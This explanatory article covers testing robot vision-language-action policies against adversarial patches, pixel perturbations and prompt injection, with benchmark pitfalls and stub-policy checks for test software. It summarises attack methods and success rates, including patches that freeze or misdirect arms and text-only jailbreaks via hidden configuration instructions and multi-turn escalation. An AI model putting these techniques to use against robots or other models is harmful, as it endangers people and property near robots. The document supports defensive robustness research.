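# Testing robot control policies against visual perturbations and prompt injection

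## Robot policies and how they can be attacked through cameras and text

A robot policy is a learned program that maps a robot's observations and an instruction to the robot's next actions. Engineers have usually written control software for one machine and one job. Many groups now take a single neural network that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it on recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained one on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and tried it on tasks including folding laundry and assembling boxes.

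Strangers can alter both the camera images and the text that a policy receives. They can change the image by putting a sticker on a table. They can also add a sentence to the command, or to a label in front of the camera, that the model may treat as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Testing a policy against such interference means running the robot, or a simulation of it, with and without the change and comparing the results. This is difficult, mostly because the robot's actions change what it sees next and because it fails fairly often even without an attack.

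### One episode, from image to movement

A robot might be given the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". One attempt at this task from a fixed starting state is called an episode or rollout. At the start, the control software takes a picture from each camera (often one facing the table and one on the robot's wrist), reads the joint angles, and passes the pictures, joint angles and instruction to the policy. The policy returns a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. In π0, a chunk holds 50 actions, each a small command to the arm and gripper. The robot carries out some or all of them, and the cycle repeats with new pictures until the bottle is in the basket or time runs out.

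How much of a chunk the robot executes before taking the next picture matters a good deal for a security test, because the robot runs open-loop between pictures and changes in the camera's view can't affect its actions. Black and colleagues ran 16 actions (0.8 seconds) between pictures on their slower arms and 25 (0.5 seconds) on their other robots. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a smaller model that also produces chunks of 50 actions. Its developers executed the whole chunk between pictures on a physical robot, but took a new picture after every action in simulation. The model therefore receives images of an altered scene fifty times as often per action in simulation as on the physical robot, so a result from one may not hold in the other.

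In principle, the loop lets the policy correct its errors. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next picture shows it there and the policy can steer back. Whether it does depends on its training. Most policies learn by imitation, which means that training adjusts the network until its output matches what a human demonstrator did in the same situation. Skilled demonstrators seldom get the gripper into a bad position, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. Black and colleagues give this as a reason for mixing polished demonstrations with rougher and more varied data.

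In theory, an imitating policy can do much worse than fail to recover. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in some cases, the error of a broad class of imitating policies grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even though the demonstrator and the robot's own dynamics are both stable. This is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how policies behave on real manipulation tasks.

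Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured whether small action errors grow or shrink over time on twelve simulated tasks. The study added a small random error to one action at a given state, about as large as the policy's ordinary prediction error, and tracked how far the disturbed run moved away from an undisturbed one. The fitted model is log(deviation after j steps) ≈ α + λj, where α accounts for the size of the initial error. A positive λ means that the error grows, and a negative λ means that it shrinks. Most states showed neither clear growth nor clear decay. Among those that did, growth was more common, and letting the policy replan after every step rarely turned growth into clear correction. The rates were modest. When the recorded actions were simply replayed, the median λ was 0.009 for picking up a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut,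 which over 24 steps multiplies an error by about 1.2 and 1.5, respectively.

A single perturbation does not usually grow into a large error, but testers should not count on the control loop to correct it either. An attacker's change can also persist, affecting the policy again with each new image. For these reasons, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of 58 attack studies, that the size of a pixel change is a poor measure of its danger and that tests should run the whole trajectory. Attacks should also start at the same point in every episode because, as *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) points out, later states tend to carry more accumulated error than earlier ones.

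### Systems that write a plan first

In some robots, a planner (a language or vision-language model) takes in the instruction and the scene and writes a plan in words or code. Separate software then turns each step into movement. Testers can read the plan, and a safety check can intervene before anything moves. An end-to-end VLA produces no such plan to read or check, since it outputs numbers for the motors.

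An injected sentence might make a planner produce a plan for an entirely different task, but the robot may not carry it out. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that many attacks that work at the level of text have no physical effect, because the object is out of reach, the robot lacks the skill or a collision limit stops the movement. A VLA produces no intermediate plan to inspect, so a tester has to infer any effect of the text from the robot's motion.

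The model in *π0.5* (2025) uses one network for two stages. It first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then generates actions from the images and that subtask. The second stage does not receive the user's original sentence. The stages also use different sets of cameras. On the mobile robots in that work, the first stage uses four cameras and the second uses three. A tester therefore has to record which stage an altered input reached.

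Separating planning from movement can protect a robot policy against reworded instructions but leave it vulnerable to visual changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system whose planner keeps rewordings of the instruction from reaching the part that produces movement. When the camera position changed, the system's success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%.

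### How the network produces an action

The older method treats movement as a kind of text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with seven billion parameters in which two vision encoders turn a picture into numerical features, a small network maps these into the space a language model uses for words, and the language model outputs an action. Each action consists of seven numbers that move, turn and open or close the gripper. For each number, the developers divided the range found in the training data into 256 equal bins, after cutting off the most extreme 1% at either end, and gave every bin its own token, the unit in which language models read and write. The model predicts seven tokens in a row, as it would predict words, and produces about six actions a second on one consumer graphics card. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same picture should give the same action,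 and a slight change to the picture either moves a number into another bin or has no effect on it. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous numbers instead, as *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains, so if a report names only "OpenVLA", it may be unclear which version was tested.

π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA use flow matching, which refines random noise into a whole chunk of actions. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, set out the arithmetic. In training, the software blends a demonstrated chunk A with noise ε to get A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the demonstration), and the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, the software starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each of the form A_(τ+0.1) = A_τ + 0.1 · v(A_τ, o). Here v is the direction the network predicts and o stands for the images,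 the text and the joint angles. An altered image thus bears on all ten steps. The random start has a practical consequence as well: the same picture can lead to different actions on two runs. To compare an attacked episode with a clean one, the tester has to fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices, or some of the difference between them will be noise.

### The LIBERO simulator

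Most of the published tests run in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A formal goal condition, such as In(bottle, basket), decides success, and the simulation stops once every part of the condition holds. Work on VLAs mostly uses four suites of ten tasks:

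- **Spatial:** the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and an identical second bowl differs from the right one only in where it stands.
- **Object:** the robot picks up a different object in each task.
- **Goal:** the objects and their layout stay the same and only the goal changes.
- **Long:** each task takes several steps.

Each task has 50 fixed starting states, according to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), so a full run takes 2,000 episodes. The fixed starts are useful for security testing because a tester can run the same episode with and without an attack.

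The weakness is that the test tasks barely differ from the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are identical, and that only the starting positions change, by almost invisible amounts. When they moved the objects further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% on most suites to zero or close to it. π0.5 still succeeded 8% to 38% of the time, depending on the suite. In one task, they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, and the robot made the same movement as before.

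In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tested how well a program could perform robot tasks with no trained policy. Their program stores the demonstrations, finds the recorded moments most similar to the present one and plays back a weighted average of the actions that followed. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO episodes. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a VLA does more than lookup, though the result does not prove that VLAs work that way.

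The overlap can mislead tests of prompt injection. If a policy takes its task from the picture and ignores the words, injected text will have no effect, and a tester could mistake that for resistance. The Goal suite is a better test because its ten tasks share one scene, so the picture alone doesn't show which task to do. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* uses this suite to check whether a policy follows instructions.

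Published clean success rates (the share of unattacked episodes in which the robot completes its task) also vary widely between papers. For π0 on the four suites, *SmolVLA* reports an average of 86.0%, Grachev and colleagues report 71.9%, and the figures from Zhou and colleagues average about 92%. Different training runs and settings probably account for much of this variation. A tester who takes a clean rate from another paper could therefore have a baseline that is wrong by twenty percentage points.

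### What a threat model has to state

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want. Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless their threat models match.

The attacker's channel can be the command, the camera image or the scene itself. Liu, Guo and colleagues distinguish altered pixels, including adversarial patches (small image regions designed to disturb the policy), from text placed in the scene. The system perceives scene text correctly but wrongly treats it as a command, so a filter for distorted images would not catch it. The statement should also give the size of the change. For pixels, this is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one pixel, and for patches it is the area.

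The main difference in what attackers know is whether they have the model's weights. A white-box attacker has them and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe the outputs. Liu, Guo and colleagues place gray-box attackers between the two, since they might know the architecture or the list of skills a robot can call on.

An attacker may want the robot to fail at its task (an untargeted attack) or to take a particular action (a targeted attack). Failure is easier to cause, because a task such as placing an object in a basket can go wrong in many ways. It is also harder to attribute to the attack, because policies also fail without one. A specific wrong action chosen by the attacker, such as delivering a different named object, seldom happens by accident, so even a few cases can be informative.

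Tae and Lee give a specific threat model for their attack on π0 and π0.5. The attacker only wants the robot to fail, and has the model's weights while preparing the attack but no access to the model once the robot is running. The attacker places a single patch in the wrist camera's view and uses the same patch for every task. It is 32 pixels across, which is about 2% of the image and two to three centimetres in reality. The attacker cannot change the weights, the training data, the instruction or the joint readings. Tae and Lee call this profile conservative, which seems fair for models whose weights anyone can download, but assuming white-box access to a company's private model would need some justification.

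### Attack or bad light

A robot may behave the same way whether it fails to detect an obstacle because of glare or because of a planted sticker. Liu, Guo and colleagues class the first as a safety failure and the second as a safety failure caused by an attacker. Because the robot's motion alone does not show the cause, testers have to measure how the policy handles ordinary variation before they attribute a failure to an attack.

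Some policies fail in most episodes when the lighting changes or the camera moves. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the LIBERO tasks in seven ways: camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and layout. The original OpenVLA succeeded in 8.1% of episodes with changed lighting and 0.8% with a moved camera, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.7% and 56.4%. More recent models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 94.92% under changed lighting for the model ABot-M0, but only 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% from a different starting pose. As *RoboSeed* cautions, the categories are not equally hard, so the gaps between them do not explain why a model fails.

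Grachev and colleagues ran nine public VLAs and their lookup program on the standard tasks and on the same 420 LIBERO-Plus variants. Four of the VLAs are shown here with the lookup program. π0-FAST is related to π0 and outputs tokens.

| Policy | LIBERO success (%) | LIBERO-Plus success (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 | −12.2 |
| π0 | 71.9 | 42.9 | −29.0 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2 | 27.9 | −54.3 |
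| π0-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 | −64.8 |
| Lookup of demonstrations | 91.7 | 82.4 | −9.3 |

Without any attack, SmolVLA lost more than half of its successes in these runs to changes that could occur in an ordinary kitchen. If an adversarial patch then caused a 50-point fall, that result would be weak evidence about the patch's design until a harmless sticker of the same size had been tested in the same episodes. π0.5 is a more informative test subject because harmless changes explain less of its failure.

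### The order of a test

It makes sense to start with a stub policy, a simple scripted program that stands in for the trained one, because mistakes at this stage have few consequences. The stub confirms that the altered image or text reaches the policy and that the scoring works. Testers can then run the real policy in simulation, where they can repeat thousands of episodes from known starting states and seeds. Hardware tests come last because episodes are slow, the light changes during the day, no two starting positions match exactly, and a wrong movement can break something. If a team starts with the physical robot and it drops a bottle, they cannot easily tell whether the attack, the test software or a change in lighting was responsible.

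## Checking the test software with a stub policy

The software that runs an attack test changes the picture or the text, passes both to the policy, sends the policy's actions to the robot, checks whether the attack succeeded and writes a log. A mistake in any of these steps can make an attack look strong or a policy look robust. Such mistakes are hard to spot with a trained policy, because it fails fairly often anyway and nobody knows in advance what it should do with a given picture.

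With a stub policy, the tester knows in advance what actions the policy will return. The stub might always move the gripper to the right, or keep it still. It accepts the same inputs as the trained policy and returns actions in the same format, so the rest of the software runs as usual. The stub itself needs no graphics card, and its behaviour doesn't vary between runs. Programmers use stubs in the same way to stand in for a database or a payment service. Some robotics tools use the word "mock" instead, although strictly a mock also checks what the other software sent it. A stub is much more useful here if it saves every picture and instruction it receives, so that the tester can check them.

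### Faults that a stub can reveal

Published benchmarks contain many faults of this kind. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. They were studying ways to make VLAs run faster, but they compared two sets of episodes in the same simulator, as an attack test does, so the same bugs could spoil either comparison.

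Several of the bugs gave the policy the wrong instruction. In one LIBERO-PRO task, the software took the instruction from an outdated filename, so the policy received "turn on the stove" while the scoring rule required the stove to be off. After Chen and colleagues corrected this bug, π0.5's success rate on the Spatial suite with altered tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. The scores for moved objects changed by five points at most, so this bug doesn't explain the collapse that Zhou and colleagues found there. In LIBERO-Plus, some instructions ended in leftover text from filenames, such as camera settings. On Object tasks with a changed camera, π0.5 succeeded 84.3% of the time with the leftover text and 92.4% without it, so the text probably caused some of the apparent sensitivity to the camera. A stub that logs each instruction exposes both bugs within one episode, if someone compares the log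 with the task definition.

The same approach works for pictures. The tester runs the stub once with the attack and once without it, then subtracts one set of saved pictures from the other. With a perturbation budget of 3/255, some pixels should differ, but none by more than three brightness levels out of 255. With a pasted patch, the difference should be zero everywhere outside the patch. This works best with a stub that makes the same movements whatever it receives, because both runs then show the same scenes and the tester can compare every picture. A trained policy may move the robot differently after the first altered picture, so later pictures may no longer match.

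The pictures the stub saves can differ from those the trained policy receives, depending on where in the software the stub saves them. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for running many VLAs on many benchmarks, reports that OpenVLA's evaluation code crops each picture before the model receives it. The OpenVLA paper doesn't mention this step, and leaving it out lowers the success rate by about three percentage points. In an attack test, the crop could cut off part of a patch near the edge of the picture. If the stub saves pictures before the crop, the log will show a complete patch that the trained policy never receives.

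Errors in the robot's position readings and in the action format can be much more damaging. Choi and colleagues found that taking the position readings for a model called X-VLA from the wrong source cut its success on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%. Confusing absolute positions with relative movements cut it to 0%. Both formats are seven numbers, so this confusion is hard to detect from the data alone. A stub can expose it by sending a command of all zeros. The arm should stay where it is if the robot expects relative movements, but will move toward the origin of its coordinate system if the robot expects absolute positions.

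A recorded demonstration can also serve as a stub. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, used recordings to study one setting that is easy to get wrong. Many policies output each part of an action as a number z on a standard scale, and separate software converts it into a physical movement a:

a = q01 + z · (q99 − q01)

Here q01 and q99 are the values below which 1% and 99% of the movements in the training data fall. Similar datasets have different values, and someone can easily load the wrong file. If the correct range runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and the wrong one from −0.6 to 0.8, a network output of z = 0.75 should produce a movement of 0.2, but the robot receives 0.45.

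Tai replayed demonstrations from LIBERO's Goal suite. With the correct values, 28 of 28 succeeded, and with values from a related dataset, 2 of 28 did. Three intermediate settings gave 17, 7 and 0 successes. On the Spatial suite, the wrong file reduced success from 26 of 26 to zero. A trained policy might correct part of the error as it goes because, unlike these replays, it responds to the camera. Still, a team that loaded the wrong file only for its attacked episodes could attribute a large drop in success to the altered picture when the file had caused it. The formula gives the size of the shift, so a team can check for this error before running a model or a simulator.

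The most useful stub for checking the scoring is one that doesn't move, because it should complete no tasks. Chen and colleagues found a RoboCasa kitchen task in which the starting counter and the destination could be the same object, so the task counted as successful before the robot had done anything. When they removed those cases, π0.5's success rate on the task fell from 20% to 0%. A motionless stub would have revealed this fault immediately. It would not reveal subtler faults, such as a rule that accepts a bottle knocked off the table and into the bin when the instruction was to pick it up. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes an audit that used targeted simulations and found both false successes and missed successes. Correcting the scoring rules changed the success rates of policies that other groups had released.

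The last check is whether a run can be repeated. A scripted stub adds no randomness, so any difference between two runs with the same seed must come from the simulator or the test software. Chen and colleagues found many such differences. In RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the seed did not control which wording of the instruction the policy received, and the position of clutter on the table depended on how many episodes the program had already run. A tester who ran all the clean episodes first and the attacked ones afterwards would therefore be comparing different scenes. A tester can catch this by running the stub twice with the same seeds in a different order and comparing the first image, the instruction and the object positions of each episode.

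Two test runs can produce the same scores even when the runs differed. LIBERO does not specify which version of MuJoCo, its physics engine, to use, and different versions render the scene slightly differently. On one task with a bowl, π0.5 succeeded 62% of the time with version 3.8.1 and 88% with version 3.3.2. A stub that ignores images would score the same with either version, so only comparing the saved images would reveal the difference.

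### Two stubs with known answers

The checks above examine one part of the software at a time. Two simple stubs can test the whole chain, from the altered picture to the reported attack success rate (ASR). The following example uses invented numbers.

The "attack" is a plain magenta square that the software pastes into the camera picture. The reacting stub moves the gripper to the left side of the table if the square is in the picture and to the right side if it isn't. The ignoring stub always moves the gripper to the right. The success predicate, the rule that decides whether the attack succeeded, holds if the gripper finishes on the left. The tester runs each stub on the same 50 episodes with and without the square.

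With the square present, the software should report an ASR of 100% for the reacting stub and 0% for the ignoring stub. Without the square, the same predicate should hold in none of the episodes for either stub. Each stub's behaviour follows entirely from its script, so there is no sampling error, and even an ASR of 98% for the reacting stub means that something is wrong.

| Stub and condition | Correct figure | A faulty figure | A likely cause |
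|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting, with square | 100% | 0% | The software pastes the square into a copy of the picture that the policy never receives |
| Reacting, with square | 100% | 50% | The software adds the square only in every second episode |
| Reacting, without square | 0% | 2% | The square from the last attacked episode is still in memory when the clean episodes begin |
| Ignoring, with square | 0% | 100% | The scoring code checks whether the attack was switched on, not where the gripper finished |

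Both stubs are necessary. Scoring code that marks every attacked episode as a success would give the correct figure for the reacting stub, and code that never records a success would give the correct figure for the ignoring stub.

The test software may still have faults even when the stub produces the expected figures. If the square appears ten steps late, the reacting stub may still have time to turn round and finish on the left, so the log should also record when the square first appeared. A test that covers two cameras and a written instruction needs a separate marker for each of the three inputs. With a shared marker, the stub could react to the table camera's image even if the wrist camera were broken, and the fault would go unnoticed. The marker for text can be a meaningless word.

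The stub should also return as many actions at a time as the trained policy does. If the trained policy runs 50 actions between pictures, a square that appears after the twentieth action and disappears before the fiftieth won't be in any picture the policy receives. A stub that takes a new picture at every step would react to that square, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the attack's timing was right.

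### Why a stub's attack success rate says nothing about a trained policy

In the example, the ASR is 100% because someone wrote a line of code that moves the gripper left so that the attack would work. Changing one condition in the script would reduce the ASR to 0% without any change to the attack. A trained policy's weaknesses come from its training data and from how its network processes pictures and words, and the script has no training data or network.

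White-box attacks need the model's weights, so they can't be run against a stub, which has none. A stub run can confirm that the software pastes a finished patch in the right place at the right size, but it can't show whether the patch disturbs a trained policy.

A stub also doesn't test the parts of the system it replaces. In many setups, the policy's own software includes the code that resizes pictures, splits the instruction into tokens and converts the network's output into movements, so replacing the policy removes that code as well. Most of the errors that Choi and colleagues describe were in this kind of code, and they found each one only by comparing intermediate values, step by step, with those from the original developers' software. After a stub run with no errors, the tester should therefore do a short run of the real policy without an attack, to see whether its success rate is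 close to the published one.

### Three public tools

Provael is an open-source project that attacks VLAs in simulation and reports an ASR. One person maintains it alongside a full-time job. In August 2026, Provael had 15 families of attack, of which 3 had been tested on a real policy and 12 only on a stub. By September it had 17 families, but still only 3 had been tested on a real policy and the other 14 only on a stub.

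The maintainer publishes these counts next to the project's best result and warns that "registered is not measured". The Provael project card defines a registered attack as one that the maintainer has implemented and tested in software that runs without a graphics card, and adds that registration implies no effect on a real policy. Neither the project card nor the two funding appeals from August and September describe how the stub behaves. It might react to attacks, ignore them or do something more complicated, so it isn't clear what passing a test against it involves.

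Provael's results show that a stub run is a poor predictor of how attacks will affect a real policy. In *I jailbroke a robot's brain with one sentence*, the maintainer, writing as theproductionagent, first reported results from a real policy on a single task. A larger run followed, testing three attack families on SmolVLA across ten tasks, and only the family that rewords the instruction had an effect. The other families, which change the picture or put text in the scene, had also passed their software tests. The project also has code to connect to π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, but as of September none of it had loaded a trained model.

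auraoneai's *vla-robustness-kit* is a much smaller package that uses a deterministic mock policy unless the user chooses another. It varies the instruction, the order of the steps in a task, and the descriptions of the camera, lighting and robot. It then reports a pass rate for each kind of change, groups the failures and recommends what further training data to collect. With the default settings, all of this describes the mock. Recommendations for data collection are of little use for a program that doesn't learn. The developers do label the output as diagnostics and not as claims about robot safety, and every report includes that warning. It would help further if each pass rate stood beside the name of the policy that produced it, since people tend to copy numbers out of reports without the warnings.

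*roboeval* (Elmaaroufi, Omar and colleagues, 2026) instead checks for faults before a run begins. The policy and the simulator each declare their action format, number of dimensions, value range, cameras, image format, position readings and language inputs. By default, roboeval does not start the first episode if the two declarations are incompatible. This should catch many of the mismatches described above with almost no overhead. *RoboScope Kit* (2026) describes a similar check and stores the agreed formats with the results.

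Such a check compares only what the developers declared. If both declarations are correct but someone has loaded the wrong scaling file, as in Tai's replays, the run could start normally and produce the wrong movements. roboeval also comes with settings for smoke runs, short runs that show whether all the parts work together. These use real policies, including π0.5, SmolVLA and OpenVLA on LIBERO. Some add a planner that writes subtasks for the VLA, so a tester can confirm which of the two receives an altered instruction. A smoke run has too few episodes to measure an attack's effect, but it tests the policy's own software, which a stub leaves out.

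### What a real-policy run costs

The usual argument for staying with a stub is that simulation with a trained model is expensive. In Provael's September account, a run of 400 episodes took 15.4 hours on a rented Nvidia L4 graphics card and cost $12.29, or about 2.3 minutes and three cents per episode. The total was 21% more than the $10.17 the maintainer had expected. A set of 200 control episodes costs about $6.15. In the August appeal, the maintainer calculated that $500 would pay for roughly 27 full runs with controls or 40 without, and preferred to include the controls.

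At this rate, 50 attacked episodes and 50 clean ones cost about $3. Provael had 42 individual attacks in September, and running all of them for 50 episodes each would cost about $65 and take 81 hours on one graphics card, excluding controls. These figures are for SmolVLA, and larger models will cost more. The time is manageable too. Choi and colleagues ran 2,000 LIBERO episodes in about 18 minutes instead of 14 hours by running 50 copies of the simulator at once and processing images in batches on a faster graphics card.

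Getting a real policy to run correctly is probably a larger obstacle than paying for computing time. In August, Provael's maintainer asked for money for computing time to test the 12 remaining families. In September, the maintainer wrote that the project was held back by a lack of working hours and a robot arm, not by computing. That seems right, given the long list of possible faults. It also means that stub-only results often reflect a shortage of labour more than of money.

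Stub-only results are still reasonable in a few situations. A team can run a stub after every code change, which would be wasteful with a trained model. A team may have built a test for a company's private policy and still be waiting for access. Some attacks rely on a sensor that the available simulator doesn't model. In each case, the team can publish the results as findings about the test software.

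A stub-only result is much harder to excuse when it is used to claim that robots are vulnerable to an attack on pictures or instructions, because open policies and a standard simulator are available and a first test is inexpensive. It is also hard to excuse counting stub-tested attacks as "coverage" of a list of threats, because the count includes every attack somebody has programmed, whether or not it works.

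### Testing the language model without the robot

A stub run uses the robot software without the trained model. The Failure-First project instead tested 124 language models on 18,345 adversarial prompts, using only text input and output, with no camera or robot. Its researchers argue that VLAs may inherit weaknesses from the language models they are built on, but say this is an analogy they have not tested end to end.

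Unlike a stub's ASR, these results are evidence about trained models, but they vary widely. Instructions hidden in configuration files worked 90% to 100% of the time on six small models. Harmful requests presented as formatting tasks worked 24% to 42% of the time on three leading models. Requests that escalated over several turns worked 80% to 90% of the time on reasoning models but only about 10% of the time on small models without reasoning. Because language models differ this much, it is hard to guess the success rate for a VLA, whose language model has had further training to output movements.

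Failure-First also designed 31 scenarios specifically for VLAs, but at the time of that account had not run them on any VLA. The researchers attributed this to limited access to the models, which is a weak reason for not testing open models such as SmolVLA and OpenVLA that anyone can download. Failure-First's later *Report 49* gives an ASR of 72.4% on these scenarios for each of two models. The two models received the same verdict in only 10 of the 31 scenarios, so they behaved quite differently despite the matching totals. Half of the valid verdicts were "partial" compliance, which appears to count as a success.

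A grader can rate a written answer as partial compliance by judging how much of a harmful request the model fulfilled. It is less clear what partial compliance would mean for an arm that moved ten centimetres towards the wrong object. Text-only results are therefore more relevant to planners than to VLAs. Even for a planner, they don't show whether the camera would have picked up the text or whether the robot could have carried out the plan.

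## Changing what the robot sees

What a robot sees can change in the scene, in the camera or in the software that handles the camera's images. A patterned cloth laid on the table changes the scene, while a laser aimed at the lens corrupts the image without changing the scene. A program on the robot's computer can alter an image that the camera recorded correctly. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security research, similarly distinguishes visual manipulation from signal manipulation, in which a physical stimulus such as sound corrupts the sensor's output before it reaches the policy.

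Most published visual tests belong to one of four classes:

| Kind of test | What changes, and where | Camera affected | What the attacker needs | Physical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | Every colour value, by at most ε, in software | Any whose pictures the attacker can intercept | Control of the picture stream and usually the model's weights | Not directly |
| Patch | Everything inside one region, in software or in the scene | One chosen camera in software, or every camera that has the printed patch in view | The weights of the target or a similar model, and access to the pictures or the scene | Yes, as a print |
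| Sensor interference | The signal inside the camera | The camera within range of the equipment | Special equipment near the robot, but no knowledge of the model | Yes |
| Ordinary variation | Viewpoint, light, objects or starting pose | Depends on the change | Nothing, or many trial runs to find the worst case | Yes |

Readable text in the picture counts as prompt injection instead.

### Small changes to every pixel

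In this test, the software adds a pattern to the whole picture, keeping the change within the perturbation budget ε. To do the same, an attacker would need to control the robot's computer or the connection to its camera. A printed object could not reproduce a pattern that covers the whole picture, and ordinary camera noise would probably mask such small differences. The test is therefore a better measure of the network's sensitivity than of what a stranger in the room could do.

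The pattern of the noise matters much more than the amount. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes altered pictures that make a policy stop moving regardless of its instruction. Across the four LIBERO suites, random noise never froze π0 or a model called SpatialVLA, and froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time. The strongest calculated patterns froze π0 59.8% of the time, SpatialVLA 73.3% and OpenVLA 95.4%.

A standard white-box method froze π0 only 2.5% of the time. A team that tested only this method could have concluded that π0 was almost immune. Freezing is a narrower outcome than failing a task, so these figures aren't comparable with the failure rates below.

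People may notice a change even when the budget is small. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes changes to the whole picture as still perceptible and changes to selected parts as almost imperceptible. In the same comparison, it describes earlier adversarial patches as highly noticeable. The paper's main tests used a budget of 4/255.

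### A patch in view

A patch changes only one region, but it can change that region completely. *CertVLA* (2026), which describes a defence, writes the altered picture as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, δ is the patch's content, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The patch may have any content and any position in either camera's picture, provided that it fits inside a square of a stated size. A proof of robustness under this definition would cover every such patch, whereas an attack test covers only the patches that somebody tried.

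Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, made white-box patches for OpenVLA, which relies on a single fixed camera. For the simulator tests, they computed each patch on the version of OpenVLA trained for the Long suite, then tested it on that version and on the versions trained for the other three suites, with 500 episodes per suite. They placed the patches where they hid neither the objects nor the robot, so that a blocked view of either could not explain a failure.

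A change of one bin in OpenVLA's output moves the arm very little, so Wang and colleagues designed patches that cause large errors. One untargeted patch pushes the action as far as possible from the correct one, and another pushes the arm in the wrong direction. A third, adapted from attacks on image classifiers, only makes the correct action less likely. The targeted patches are meant to hold chosen parts of the action at zero, for example to stop the arm from moving along one axis.

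| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| Untargeted: correct position less likely | 100 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Untargeted: largest position error | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Untargeted: wrong direction | 96.2 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 89.7 |
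| Targeted: no change of position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted: no rotation about the x-axis | 94.0 | 37.4 | 51.2 | 87.6 | 67.6 |

These results are very strong, and random noise explains little of them, although the noise patch did raise failures on the Spatial suite by 13.5 points. The abstract's "up to a 100% reduction" in task success is easy to misread. OpenVLA already failed 23.5% of the time without a patch, so a patch can add at most 76.5 percentage points to the failure rate.

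The simple patch adapted from image classifiers caused nearly as many failures as the best patch designed for robots, which was built to maximise position error, but it produced smaller action errors. Wang and colleagues divided each error by the largest possible error for that part of the action and averaged the results. The average was 11.4% for the classifier-style patch and 17.9% for the position-error patch. The wrong-direction patch averaged 14.5% yet caused fewer failures than the classifier-style patch, so the size of the action error is a poor guide to whether the task will fail.

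The targeted attacks were scored by the number of failed tasks, which is limited evidence of control over the robot because an arm can fail a task without making the movement the attacker chose. The recorded paths do show less motion along the targeted axis. Holding the rotation about the x-axis at zero caused the fewest failures, probably because many of the tasks don't need that rotation.

Wang and colleagues also report results for a "physical" setting, in which they calculated the patches from recordings of real robots but tested them in simulation, using LIBERO. The patch designed to cause the largest position error still caused 100% failure, but the failure rate for the targeted patch that blocked movement along the first position axis fell from 99.5% to 68.7%. They ran separate trials on an actual arm.

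### Patches made on a different model

An attacker without the weights of a robot's policy may still be able to download a similar model and make a patch for it. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such patches transfer to other models in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. Their method, UPA-RFAS, produces one patch for all tasks by disturbing the numerical features that a model extracts from pictures. The patch covers 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, or about 5% of it. They made the simulator patch on the version of OpenVLA trained for the Long suite and used no information about the target models beyond their public names.

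| Model tested | Relation to the source model | Clean success (%) | Success with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Long suite only | Same model | 53.7 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | Built on OpenVLA | 98.25 | 5.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | Built on OpenVLA | 97.0 | 43.5 |
| π0 | Different design and training data | 92.0 | 86.0 |

The averages for the transfer tests come from 100 episodes per suite. The separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models succeeded 66% of the time on Spatial, 43% on Object, 62% on Goal and only 3% on Long. The patch's pattern seems to matter, because four of the older patches also left success on Long at 3% or 4%, while two others left it at 25% and 62%. Including a random patch in the same comparison would have shown more clearly whether any conspicuous square would lower success this much.

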